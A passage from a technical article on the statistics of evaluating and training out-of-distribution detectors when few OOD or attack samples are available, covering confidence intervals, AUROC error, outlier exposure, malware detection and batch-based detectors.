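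Intervals this wide also occur in medical studies. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* tested its classifier on 50 patients, of whom 12 had malignant tumours. According to the paper, detecting 11 of the 12 would give an exact interval of 61.5% to 99.8% for the detection rate, so a measured miss rate of 8% would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 40%.

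### What does a test with no misses prove?

A detector with miss rate p catches n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 attacks and no misses, the bound is 13.9%, so a perfect score still allows the detector to miss about one attack in seven. With 300 attacks, the bound is 1.0%. (The table above gives 16.8% for 20 attacks because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each tail.)

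A common shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n trials with no events. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 20 attacks the rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples of more than 30. The rule works only at the 95% level, whereas *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an expression that allows any level. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula above raises the bound for 20 attacks to 20.6%.

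The same formula gives the number of attacks a tester needs. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 attacks, and the detector has to catch all of them. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 attacks, and below 0.1% takes 2,995, again with no misses. If one miss is allowed, showing a rate below 1% takes about 470 attacks instead of 299.

### AUROC has two sample sizes

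AUROC compares OOD inputs with ID inputs, so its standard error depends on how many there are of each. The usual formula comes from Hanley and McNeil. For an AUROC of A, measured on n OOD inputs and m ID inputs with no tied scores, it is:

SE = √([A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nm))

Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one random ID input. Q₂ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random ID inputs. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) derives the formula from these two probabilities. Hanley and McNeil estimated Q₁ and Q₂ by assuming the scores follow exponential distributions, which gives Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), where A is the AUROC. The tester then needs only the AUROC and the two sample sizes.

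| OOD inputs | ID inputs | Standard error at AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.021 |
| 655 | 10,000 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.002 |

With only 20 OOD inputs, going from 100 ID inputs to a million barely changes the error in AUROC. Nicholls explains why by splitting the variance into one term for the ID inputs and one for the OOD inputs. Each OOD input contributes the share of ID inputs that it outscores, and AUROC is the average of these shares. More ID inputs make each share more precise, but the average is still over only 20 shares. If those 20 OOD inputs happen to be unusually easy to detect, the tester can't discover this by adding ID inputs.

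In the ten-image example, the four letters' shares are 6/6, 6/6, 5/6 and 4/6. A method by DeLong and colleagues, which Nicholls also describes, calculates the standard error from the spread of these shares and the spread of the corresponding shares for the digits. The result is 0.12. With unlimited digits and the same letter shares, the standard error would still be 0.08.

DeLong's method needs all the scores but doesn't assume they follow a particular distribution. Nicholls compared it with the Hanley-McNeil approach on 40 sets of results from a program that predicts how molecules bind to proteins. The two agreed closely, differing most on sets with only 8 and 16 molecules in the smaller class. He suggests the simpler Hanley-McNeil formula may be more trustworthy there, since DeLong's method must estimate a spread from very few values. Both methods assume independent inputs, so *Artificial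 Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley-McNeil approximation may understate the uncertainty when several samples come from the same patient.

The method used to calculate the confidence interval also matters. With 20 OOD inputs and 10,000 ID inputs, a measured AUROC of 0.90 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.81 to 0.99. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated tests with 20 samples in each class and a true AUROC of 0.9. Three types of 95% interval contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. An interval calculated on the logit scale, which stretches out values close to 0 and 1, contained it about 95% of the time. In the example above, the logit interval is 0.77 to 0.96, which extends further below 0.90 than above it. It can't be calculated when the measured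 AUROC is exactly 1, which is quite likely when a good detector is tested on only 20 OOD inputs.

Kottas and colleagues also tested a simple interval that uses only the AUROC and the total number of samples. When one class was nine times as large as the other, the interval typically contained the true AUROC just 76% to 78% of the time. The imbalance is far greater with 20 attacks and 10,000 benign inputs. Treating them as 10,020 samples gives a standard error of about 0.003, but the actual standard error is 0.046.

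### The threshold is also an estimate

FPR95 has another source of error, because a threshold that accepts 95% of a limited ID test set won't accept exactly 95% of all ID data. With m ID inputs in the test set, the share of all ID data it rejects varies around 5% with a standard error of about √(0.05 × 0.95/m). That is 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 ID inputs and 1.6 with the 181 ID scans in OpenMIBOOD's brain-scan benchmark.

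The effect on the miss rate depends on how many OOD inputs score close to the threshold. If the miss rate changes by r points for every one-point change in the false-alarm rate, the two errors combine approximately as follows:

SE of FPR95 ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n + r² × 0.05 × 0.95/m)

For a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and the curve shape that Hanley and McNeil assume, the miss rate at 5% false alarms is 28% and r is about 1.6. With 20 OOD inputs and 10,000 ID inputs, the error is 10 points from the OOD sample and 0.3 points from the threshold. The surgical-video benchmark has 427 ID frames and an average of about 25,000 OOD frames per set. There, the same detector would have an error of 0.3 points from the OOD sample and 1.7 points from the threshold, so collecting more OOD frames would barely reduce the total error.

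A threshold error also shifts the measured miss rate in the same direction on every OOD set tested with that threshold, so averaging over several sets doesn't remove it. But if the operator will deploy that exact threshold, the measured miss rate is a fair estimate for it. The uncertainty from the threshold is then in the false-alarm rate, which may not be 5%.

### Shrinking real benchmarks to 655 images

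In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested whether results on their small OOD set could be trusted. The set has 655 images, which is tiny for an ImageNet benchmark. They are mislabelled images from the ImageNet-1K validation set that show things outside its 1,000 classes, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel.

The team took 14 other OOD sets, with between 2,000 and 50,000 images each, and eight image classifiers. For each of the 112 pairings, they chose whichever of 21 detectors had the lowest FPR95 on the full OOD set. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images and measured the chosen detector's FPR95 on every one. The threshold came from 48,365 ID images and stayed the same throughout. These are some of the results for the classifier EVA02-L:

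| OOD set | FPR95 on the full set | Average over 1,000 subsets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.21% | 1.21% | 0.43 points |
| NINCO | 16.89% | 16.90% | 1.36 points |
| SSB-hard | 33.13% | 33.18% | 1.82 points |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.17% | 48.16% | 1.89 points |

In all 112 pairings, the average FPR95 over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the full-set value. Chance would produce differences of about this size, since an average of 1,000 draws with a standard deviation of 1.9 points has a standard error of 0.06 points. When the threshold is fixed, the expected FPR95 of a random subset equals the full-set value, and these results confirm that shrinking an OOD set doesn't raise or lower FPR95 on average.

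The standard deviations matched the binomial formula to within 0.10 points, after a correction for drawing from a limited pool. The correction multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the full set and n is the number of images drawn. It matters most for ImageNet-O, where 655 images are a third of the set, lowering the expected standard deviation from 1.50 points to 1.23. The uncorrected value is the right one for someone who has 655 new images and no larger pool to draw from. For the team's own set, where the best detector for EVA02-L misses 65.0% of the images, the standard error is 1.86 points.

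Averaged over the 14 OOD sets, the standard deviation was 1.39 to 1.80 points, depending on the classifier. The spread between OOD sets was seven to 11 times as large, at 12.7 to 16.4 points. (This spread also appears to be a standard deviation, since the full range for EVA02-L is 47 points.) With 655 images, the choice of OOD set affected the result far more than which images were drawn.

That comparison doesn't hold for a few dozen samples. With 20 images instead of 655, the standard error is nearly six times as large, or about 8 to 10 points for these detectors. Sampling noise would then be more than half as large as the differences between OOD sets, and a tester could easily mistake an unlucky sample for a harder kind of data.

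Rozumnyi and colleagues also ranked all 21 detectors on every subset and compared each ranking with the one on the full set. The average rank correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. But with 21 detectors, many of them far apart, the correlation can stay high even if the top few change order between subsets. On the team's own set, the best two detectors for each classifier were never more than 2.8 points apart in the results table (the supplementary text says 2.6), which isn't much more than the standard error. The team therefore presents its top scores as the strongest it found, without claiming a definitive order. A paired comparison on the same images might detect a difference between two detectors that is too small to establish from these standard errors.

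The 1.86 points also depend on the team's stated assumption that the 655 images are independent draws from the distribution that produces such images. The way the images were selected makes this questionable. Annotators examined 2,597 candidates and kept the 655 for which they could agree on a class outside ImageNet-1K. They left out another 980 because the evidence didn't settle what the images showed. If detectors do better or worse on images that people find hard to identify, the measured miss rate will differ from the rate for the wider group, and the standard error doesn't include that difference.

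### Can a test set ever certify a very low miss rate?

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) use this problem to argue against test sets in general in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images*. They start from the failure rates that safety engineers accept. The strictest level in one international standard allows one failure in 10,000 uses for equipment that operates only occasionally, and key aircraft components must fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Even with perfectly random sampling, showing that a detector misses fewer than one OOD input in 10,000 would take about 30,000 OOD inputs without a miss.

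Their main objection is that image datasets are not random samples. Someone chooses the classes and searches for pictures of them, and the search may favour images that are easier or harder than those a model will meet in use. For a sample of n images from a population of N, they give the expected squared error of the measured accuracy as:

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the model's accuracy from one image to the next, which is at most 1/4, and ρ is the correlation between an image being in the sample and the model getting it right. Random sampling makes ρ so small that the formula reduces to the ordinary one, and the error shrinks as n grows. With hand-picked images, ρ is unknown, and the tester can't estimate it from the sample. The best bound Goldman and Tsotsos can then prove is roughly σ², whatever n is, which is useless because it allows an error of up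 to 50 percentage points.

The paper draws too strong a conclusion from one example. It assumes a correlation ρ of 0.1, calculates that a sample of half the population would then have an error of up to about 5 points, and concludes that a tester needs at least half of all possible images to get that close. But the paper's own limit on ρ rules out a correlation of 0.1 when the sample is a tiny fraction of the population, as every image dataset is. The example therefore doesn't show how large the error would be in a normal test set. The general bound is also a worst case, and real errors may be much smaller.

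If the collected samples are unrepresentative, collecting more of them the same way makes testers more confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose a detector misses 20% of all new attacks but only 5% of those that testers manage to collect, because attacks that are easy to notice are also easier to collect. With 20 collected attacks, the tester would measure a miss rate of about 5%, with a standard error of 5 points. With 10,000, the standard error would fall to 0.2 points, but the estimate would still be 15 points too low.

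Goldman and Tsotsos apply their argument directly to OOD detectors. A developer who tries to make a model safe by rejecting unfamiliar inputs relies on the detector's miss rate, which was measured on a test set with the same flaws. Their argument applies only where someone must demonstrate that a failure rate is below a specific threshold. It does not rule out weaker claims, such as that a detector catches most attacks of a known kind.

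When OOD inputs are rare, a system's overall failure rate can also be far lower than its detector's miss rate. A few dozen attacks might be enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 10%, but claiming a lower failure rate for the whole system depends on the base rate of attacks, which an attacker can raise at will.

Random samples are sometimes possible. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year, which can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays if they change little from year to year. A security team can build a similar sample of benign activity by recording everything on its network, but it has no such record of attacks that nobody has seen yet.

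## How many OOD examples does a detector need for training or tuning?

A security team with 40 real attacks may want to use some of them to build the detector as well as to test it. Whether a shortage matters at this stage depends on the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel's largest-probability detector needs only a classifier trained on ID data, so it works equally well whether the developer has 10,000 OOD samples or none. Other detectors rely on auxiliary outliers, which are OOD examples for tuning or training, and these detectors can get worse when outliers are scarce. (Some detectors also adapt to the batch of inputs under test, which is a separate problem.)

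### Tuning a few settings

ODIN uses OOD data to choose two numbers, a temperature T and a perturbation size ε. It starts with the raw score z that the classifier gives each class and divides it by T before converting the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. ODIN then shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the largest probability. This probability tends to rise more for ID images than for OOD images, which makes the two groups easier to separate. The OOD score is one minus the largest probability for the altered image.

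To tune ODIN, the developer tries many combinations of the temperature T and perturbation size ε on held-out OOD images, such as the 1,000 that Liang and colleagues set aside from each dataset, and keeps the one with the lowest miss rate. A poor choice makes ODIN less accurate but doesn't change the underlying classifier.

The Mahalanobis detector has more to tune. The developer runs the ID training data through the classifier and records the features, the internal numbers that each layer computes. For each layer ℓ, this gives a mean μ for every class c and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The distance from a new input's features h to the nearest class mean is:

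d_ℓ(x) = min over c of (h_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (h_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)

The OOD score is a weighted sum of these distances, with one weight per layer. The means and covariances come from ID data alone, but the weights usually come from a logistic regression fitted to labelled ID and OOD samples. If the only OOD samples are 20 blurry images, the regression may put most of the weight on a layer that responds to blur, and the detector may then miss sharp images of unfamiliar objects.

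Tuning on OOD data doesn't guarantee a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Optimization* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared ODIN with Generalized ODIN, a later version that avoids this tuning. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, Generalized ODIN had an average AUROC of 80.4%, against 77.1% for ODIN. It also did better with TinyImageNet as ID data, but slightly worse with a collection of scenes.

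### Training on auxiliary outliers

Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, changes the classifier itself. In each training step, the developer shows the network a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of outliers. The network learns to name the correct class for ID images and to spread its probability evenly over all K known classes for outliers. The loss that training minimises is:

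loss = average over ID images of [−log p_y(x)] + ω × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, and ω sets the weight of the outliers in the loss. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an outlier a 91% probability of being in one class and 1% for each of the others. The outlier's part of the loss is 4.15. It would be 2.30, the lowest possible value, if every class got 10%. Training therefore pushes the network to be less confident about images like this one, and the developer hopes the network will also be less confident about OOD images it has never seen.

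Training on many outliers can greatly improve detection. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used CIFAR-100 as ID data and a shrunken version of ImageNet as outliers. Outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 19.5% over six OOD test sets, compared with 80.3% for the largest-probability detector. The benefit was less consistent on a harder benchmark, with 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as outliers. Outlier exposure reduced FPR95 from 70.4% to 59.1% on near-OOD data, but its 55.0% on far-OOD data was slightly worse than the 54.5% without outliers.

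### How few outliers are enough?

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) varied the number of training outliers from one to the full collection, doubling it each time. They studied anomaly detection, in which the detector learns what is normal without class labels. In their main ImageNet task, one of 30 classes was normal and the other 29 were test anomalies. The training outliers came from thousands of other ImageNet classes. They repeated the experiment with each of the 30 classes as the normal one and averaged the results.

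The team compared an ordinary two-class classifier, which learns to separate normal images from outliers, with a hypersphere classifier, which pulls normal images towards a central point and pushes outliers away from it. If φ(x) is the hypersphere classifier's output for an image, its loss is ‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image and −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier. Without outliers, the hypersphere classifier still learns to gather normal images together, whereas the two-class classifier has no second class to learn from.

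About 256 random outliers were enough for the two-class classifier to beat the previous best AUROC on this task, 91.6%, which came from a method that used no outliers. With the full collection of outliers, it reached 97.7%. The hypersphere classifier was better with fewer than about 32 outliers, but on CIFAR-10 the two-class classifier overtook it with only eight.

Liznerski and colleagues also report that a hypersphere classifier given a single well-chosen outlier can reach an AUROC of 79.3%, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. But they found that outlier with a search guided by AUROC on the test set, which a developer without test labels can't do. When they searched for the worst outlier instead, the AUROC was 39.2%, which is worse than guessing. The two-class classifier ranged from 26.3% with the worst outlier to 75.5% with the best. One outlier can therefore help or harm a detector, and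 for the hypersphere classifier even the best one was only about as useful as 32 random ones.

The figure of 256 also depends on the task being fairly easy. When all but one of the classes were normal and the remaining class was the anomaly, both classifiers needed more outliers to do well, presumably because an anomaly has more ways to resemble a normal image when the normal images are more varied. This harder task is closer to the usual OOD benchmark, where the ID data have many classes, and to a network that carries many kinds of benign traffic.

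In another test, the detector had to find defects in manufactured items such as screws and bottles. The number of outliers made little difference because they were random photographs, which provide almost no information about what a damaged screw looks like. Even with the full collection of photographs, the hypersphere classifier's AUROC was about 70%, compared with about 99% for a specialised method.

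A pretrained model can sometimes remove the need for outliers. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, had an AUROC of 99.88% on the 30-class ImageNet task with no further training, using only the name of the normal class. Training it further with outliers raised this to 99.90%. But on handwritten digits, CLIP alone reached 59.0%, and training with outliers raised this to 96.0%. A developer can skip the outliers only if the model already learned the relevant differences in its earlier training, which is hard to know in advance for a new kind of attack.

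Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with many more outliers. Their detector, HOOD, trains the network so that its features for ID images are statistically independent of its features for outliers. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data and took between 1,000 and 10 million outliers from a collection of small images. Performance fell only slightly as they reduced the number of outliers to 10,000, or 0.1% of the largest set, and dropped more noticeably below that.

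That is a large reduction for someone with 10 million images, but the smallest set tested had 1,000, so the experiment doesn't show that HOOD would work with 40. The figures of 256 and 10,000 are compatible because they come from different tasks, methods and definitions of success. A detector can need far fewer outliers to beat an older method than to reach the point where more outliers stop helping.

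### Does number or variety matter more?

A set of 10,000 outliers usually contains more kinds of image than a set of 100, so comparing sets of different sizes doesn't separate the effect of number from the effect of variety. Yao and colleagues varied the two separately, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. When they used fewer images but kept all 1,000 outlier categories, the performance of every method they tested stayed fairly stable. When they removed categories but kept the number fixed at 10% of the images, every method got significantly worse.

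They also give a mathematical reason. With probability at least 1 − δ, they prove, a detector's error on future data is no greater than:

training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)) + β

M is the number of training samples, and β depends on the error of the best possible detector. Good training shrinks the reducible error. The complexity term depends on how flexible the model is. The shift error measures how badly a detector that is ideal for the auxiliary outliers could do on real OOD data. Collecting more outliers of the same kinds shrinks the square-root term but doesn't change the shift error. Adding new kinds can reduce the shift error by ruling out detectors that handle the old kinds but fail on the new ones.

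This explains the pattern but doesn't prove that variety always helps, since lowering an upper limit on the error needn't lower the error itself. Neither the limit nor the experiment shows much about very small sets of outliers. M counts ID samples and outliers together, so with 50,000 ID images the square-root term is almost the same for 20 outliers as for 2,000. If the team started from all of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, 10% of them is still about 128,000.

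Liznerski and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that variety is less important than one might expect. They used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for CIFAR-10 and increased the number of classes from one to 100. Performance rose with the number of classes, but a single class already worked well. For instance, a classifier trained to tell cars from beavers was also good at telling cars from other things. They also concluded that having many samples is enough for the two-class classifier to beat the hypersphere classifier.

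But this experiment changed the number of outlier classes and the number of outlier images together. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so one class gave 500 outliers and 100 classes gave 50,000. The improvement could come from either the extra classes or the extra images. The normal data also had only one class, and a few kinds of outlier help more in that case. For ID data with many classes, the experiment by Yao and colleagues is better evidence.

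The difficulty of the outliers matters too. Lin and colleagues ranked their outliers by how confidently an ordinary classifier mistook them for ID images, divided them into eight equal groups and trained HOOD on one group at a time. HOOD did best with groups slightly easier than average, and worse with the hardest and easiest groups. The choice of group affected performance more than the number of outliers did. The search for the best and worst single outliers gave a partly similar result, as images with colours like those of the normal class were more often among the worst.

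With only a few dozen attacks, number and variety are hard to separate in practice, because 20 samples can represent at most 20 kinds of attack and can easily represent fewer. Twenty attacks from different families are likely to be more useful for training than 20 versions of one attack, so a developer who can collect only a few more should look for missing families.

The experiments with outliers date from 2022 to 2024 and mostly used networks trained from scratch. Their exact numbers may not hold for detectors built on newer pretrained models, as the CLIP results suggest. The experiments also used photographs, for which outliers are easy to download.

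### Malware detection with 25 to 100 examples

Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested much smaller training sets on malware. They criticise earlier work for assuming that developers have about as much OOD data as ID data, an assumption they call unrealistic in security. Their experiment varies the number of OOD samples used for training, so it can't show what happens when the test set is small.

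They began with a network that reads the raw bytes of a file and classifies it as malicious or benign. They then ran each file through the network 32 times with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, here with a probability of 10%. Developers normally use dropout only during training. If the 32 results vary a lot, the classification is probably uncertain.

The team computed two groups of features from these results. The output features measure how uncertain the final predictions are. The spread features measure, for each layer, the largest angle-based distance between any two of the 32 internal representations. The team then trained a second, much simpler model to separate ID from OOD files using these features. This model was either a logistic regression or a random forest that combines the votes of 500 decision trees.

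One OOD set contained 363 malicious files from families that weren't in the network's training data. The other contained malware from a Brazilian financial organisation. The team trained the second model on 100, 50 or 25 files from each class, tested it on all the remaining files, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The table gives the average results for the random forest with both groups of features, each followed by its standard deviation over the splits.

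| Training files per class | AUROC, new families | Detection rate, new families | AUROC, Brazilian malware | Detection rate, Brazilian malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.791 ± 0.011 | 78.4% ± 4.5 | 0.839 ± 0.010 | 79.7% ± 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.782 ± 0.014 | 76.4% ± 5.7 | 0.813 ± 0.016 | 77.2% ± 5.4 |
| 25 | 0.770 ± 0.018 | 74.3% ± 8.4 | 0.776 ± 0.024 | 73.6% ± 8.3 |

The detector got worse with fewer training files. The size of the test set can't explain the decline, because files left out of training were added to the test set. For the new families, cutting the number of training files from 100 to 25 raised the number of OOD test files from 263 to 338.

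The average loss was fairly small, but the results became less predictable. With 25 files per class, the standard deviation of the detection rate on new families was 8.4 points, about twice the average loss of 4.1 points. If a team has only one set of 25 attacks, which attacks are in it could matter more than having 25 instead of 100. The detection rates are also hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues don't report the corresponding false-alarm rates.

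Adding features didn't always help when there were few files. With 100 files per class from the new families, using both groups of features instead of the output features alone raised the logistic regression's score slightly, from 0.789 to 0.793. With 25 per class, it lowered the score from 0.778 to 0.766. Each extra feature adds a weight to estimate, and 25 files per class may be too few to estimate it well.

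The same method needed even fewer examples in some other tasks. For a digit classifier, the team trained the random forest on pictures of clothing as OOD data and tested it on Japanese characters. AUROC fell only from 0.979 with 1,000 training images per class to 0.969 with ten. The method probably needs few examples because the random forest only has to combine a few measures of uncertainty that already differ between ID and OOD inputs, whereas outlier exposure has to change a whole network.

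A small sample can still produce a poor detector, and performance can vary widely from one sample to the next. In a language task, the logistic regression on output features learned from Tongan text as its OOD data, then had to detect five other languages. Its AUROC averaged 0.857 (standard deviation 0.115) with 100 examples per class and 0.791 (standard deviation 0.244) with ten.

The digit and language tests used different OOD datasets for training and testing, but the malware tests didn't. Files from the same malware family could appear in both the training and test sets, so the detector may have learned to recognise particular families. It could perform worse on a new family than the table suggests.

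### What happens if the tester reuses the same samples?

If a developer tunes a detector on all 40 available attacks and then reports its performance on the same 40, the result will usually look too good. Suppose the developer tries ten settings, each with a true miss rate of 20%. By chance, some will miss fewer than eight of the 40 attacks. If the results for the ten settings are independent, the best one will miss 4.3 attacks on average, so the developer will report a miss rate of about 11% when the true rate is still 20%.

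With 10,000 OOD samples, the same procedure would give about 19.4%. The bias is much larger with 40 samples because the results vary more, so the best one tends to be further from the true rate by chance. In practice, the settings would tend to miss the same attacks, which would make the bias smaller. A correlation of 0.75 between the results would cut it roughly in half. But developers often try far more than ten settings. For ODIN, ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes already make 210 combinations.

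Training and testing on the same attacks is worse, because a large network can memorise 40 examples. It could detect all of them and still miss every new attack.

### The cost of splitting 40 samples

The developer can remove this bias by tuning on 20 attacks and testing on the other 20, provided they don't change the settings after seeing the test result. However, the smaller test set makes the result less precise.

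| | Test on 40 | Test on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error when the true miss rate is 20% | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 95% Wilson interval when the detector misses one in five | 10.5% to 34.8% | 8.1% to 41.6% |
| 95% upper bound when the detector misses none | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Standard error of AUROC at 0.78, with many ID inputs | 0.043 | 0.061 |

Twenty attacks aren't many for tuning either. Suppose one setting misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%, and their misses are independent. A developer who compares them on 20 attacks and breaks ties at random will choose the worse one about 19% of the time. The expected miss rate of the chosen setting is about 12%. Choosing at random would give 15%, so the 20 attacks lower the expected miss rate by about three points.

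Whether to train on some of the 40 attacks and accept a wider interval depends on how much the detector has to learn. It makes sense to keep all 40 for the test if the detector can take its settings from ID data or from a public OOD dataset that resembles the attacks, but some must go into training if it has to learn what an attack looks like.

However, the developer may not be able to detect the benefit of more training examples. In the malware experiment, going from 25 to 50 training files per class raised the random forest's AUROC by 0.012 on new families and by 0.037 on the Brazilian malware. Both gains are smaller than the standard error of 0.061 for a test on 20 attacks.

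A random split can also leave some bias. If the 40 attacks come from four families of ten, both halves will almost certainly contain members of every family, and the test will measure how well the detector recognises families it has already seen. To measure performance on new families, the developer has to keep all of each family on one side of the split. The test half would then have 20 attacks from only two families.

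## Do detectors that compare whole batches fail when few inputs are OOD?

Most of the detectors described so far score each input alone. In the ten-image example, the letter at 0.90 would still score 0.90 if the tester removed the other three letters. But some detectors calculate each score partly from the other inputs in the test, so removing three letters could change the score of every remaining image.

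With these detectors, a random subset of the OOD data needn't give the same miss rate on average as the full set, because a different test set produces different scores. Performance can therefore really fall when OOD samples are scarce. (Auxiliary outliers also change a detector, but the developer picks those before deployment.)

The total number of inputs and the share that are OOD can both matter. If a tester has 10,000 ID inputs and cuts the OOD inputs from 2,000 to five, the total falls only from 12,000 to 10,005, but the OOD share falls from 17% to 0.05%.

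### Correcting scores with a regression

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the test batch to correct the scores of an existing detector. They run every test image through a classifier and record its features z and its original score ŝ. They then find the weights β that best predict the scores from the features across the whole batch:

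β̂ = (ZᵀZ)⁺ZᵀŜ

Z has one row of features per image, Ŝ lists the original scores, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when the ordinary inverse doesn't. Each image's revised score is zᵀβ̂. This linear revision needs no labels. If the classifier is overconfident about one OOD image, the regression can move its score closer to the scores of images with similar features.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, linear revision cut the average FPR95 of Hendrycks and Gimpel's largest-probability detector from 51.4% to 12.3%, but it raised ODIN's FPR95 from 35.8% to 37.9%. Each test used 10,000 ID images and 2,000 OOD images.

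To study the effect of size, the team kept five ID images for every OOD image while reducing the ID images from 10,000 to 10 and the OOD images from 2,000 to two. They repeated the smaller tests more often, up to 10,000 times, to average out noise. The revision changed nothing when the number of images was close to or below the number of features, 128. For example, a regression with 128 weights can reproduce 60 scores exactly, so the "corrected" scores are the same as the originals. With somewhat more images, the revision could lower AUROC, and it improved results consistently only above 500 ID images.

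In a separate experiment, they fixed the total at 5,000 images and varied the ID share from 5% to 95%. The revision still helped when only 20% to 40% of the images were ID, but it made the results worse when the share was lower. The failure they describe therefore comes from having too few ID images, a problem that a security team with plenty of benign data doesn't have.

Fan and colleagues also tested a version that processes images in batches, and found that batch size hardly mattered, with an FPR95 of 15.1% for batches of 32 and 12.3% for all the data at once. This doesn't show that 32 images are enough, because this version adds each batch to running totals of ZᵀZ and ZᵀŜ, so the later batches benefit from thousands of earlier images.

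### Matching a batch to the known classes

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *OT-DETECTOR*, use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move mass from one set of points to another. Their detector relies on CLIP, which can measure how well an image matches a written label. Each of the N images in a batch starts with a mass of 1/N, and each of the K class labels must receive a mass of 1/K. Moving mass from image i to label j costs c_ij, which is one minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP features. The detector finds the amounts p_ij that minimise:

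Σ c_ij p_ij − (1/ε)H(P)

H(P) is the entropy of the transport plan, which favours spreading the mass out, and ε controls how much this matters. The score of image i is then:

S(xᵢ) = α maxⱼ p_ij + (1 − α)(1 − Σⱼ c_ij p_ij)

A low S suggests that the image is OOD, because either little of its mass goes to any one label or the transport cost of that mass is high. The weight α balances these two terms. Every label has to receive the same total mass, so each image's score depends on the rest of the batch.

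Liu and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as ID data and varied the batch size. These are the averages over four OOD sets:

| Images per batch | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60.4% | 86.6% |
| 128 | 42.8% | 90.3% |
| 256 | 39.6% | 91.1% |
| 512 | 36.2% | 91.8% |
| 2,048 | 29.0% | 93.2% |
| Full test set | 23.7% | 94.5% |

MCM, a CLIP-based detector that scores each image alone, had an FPR95 of 42.7%, so OT-DETECTOR needed more than 128 images per batch to beat it. This comparison favors OT-DETECTOR, which also crops each image in 256 random ways and combines the features of the most informative crops, a step that doesn't need a batch. With the same cropping, MCM's FPR95 fell to 38.7%, which OT-DETECTOR beat only with batches of 512 or more.

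The constraint on the labels helps explain why performance is so poor on small batches. With 16 images and 1,000 labels, each image has a mass of 1/16, but each label can receive only 1/1,000. At most 1.6% of the mass of a perfect photograph of a jay can therefore go to the label "jay", and the rest must go to labels that don't fit.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector is sensitive to batch size and can't evaluate single inputs in real time. They don't state the share of OOD images in each batch, so the experiment shows the effect of batch size but not of OOD share. They also chose α separately for each OOD dataset, which an operator facing unknown attacks couldn't do.

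### Testing a group as a whole

A two-sample test takes two groups of inputs and asks whether they come from the same distribution. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity within each group to the similarity between them. For n ID inputs x and n test inputs y, the estimate is:

MMD² = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ over i ≠ j of [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ)]

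Here k is a measure of similarity. If both groups come from the same distribution, the estimate averages zero.

In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) measured similarity with a network trained to recognise altered versions of the same image. Their variant of the test first calculates the MMD² between the test group and an ID group. It then pools two ID groups, splits the pool at random many times and calculates the MMD² for each split. If few of these ID-only values are as large as the first value, the test group is probably OOD.

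They applied it to groups of 3 to 20 images, with ImageNet as ID data. The table gives the AUROC for telling OOD groups from ID groups.

| Images in the group | ImageNet-O | iNaturalist plants | Altered ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.3% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 99.2% | 84.0% |
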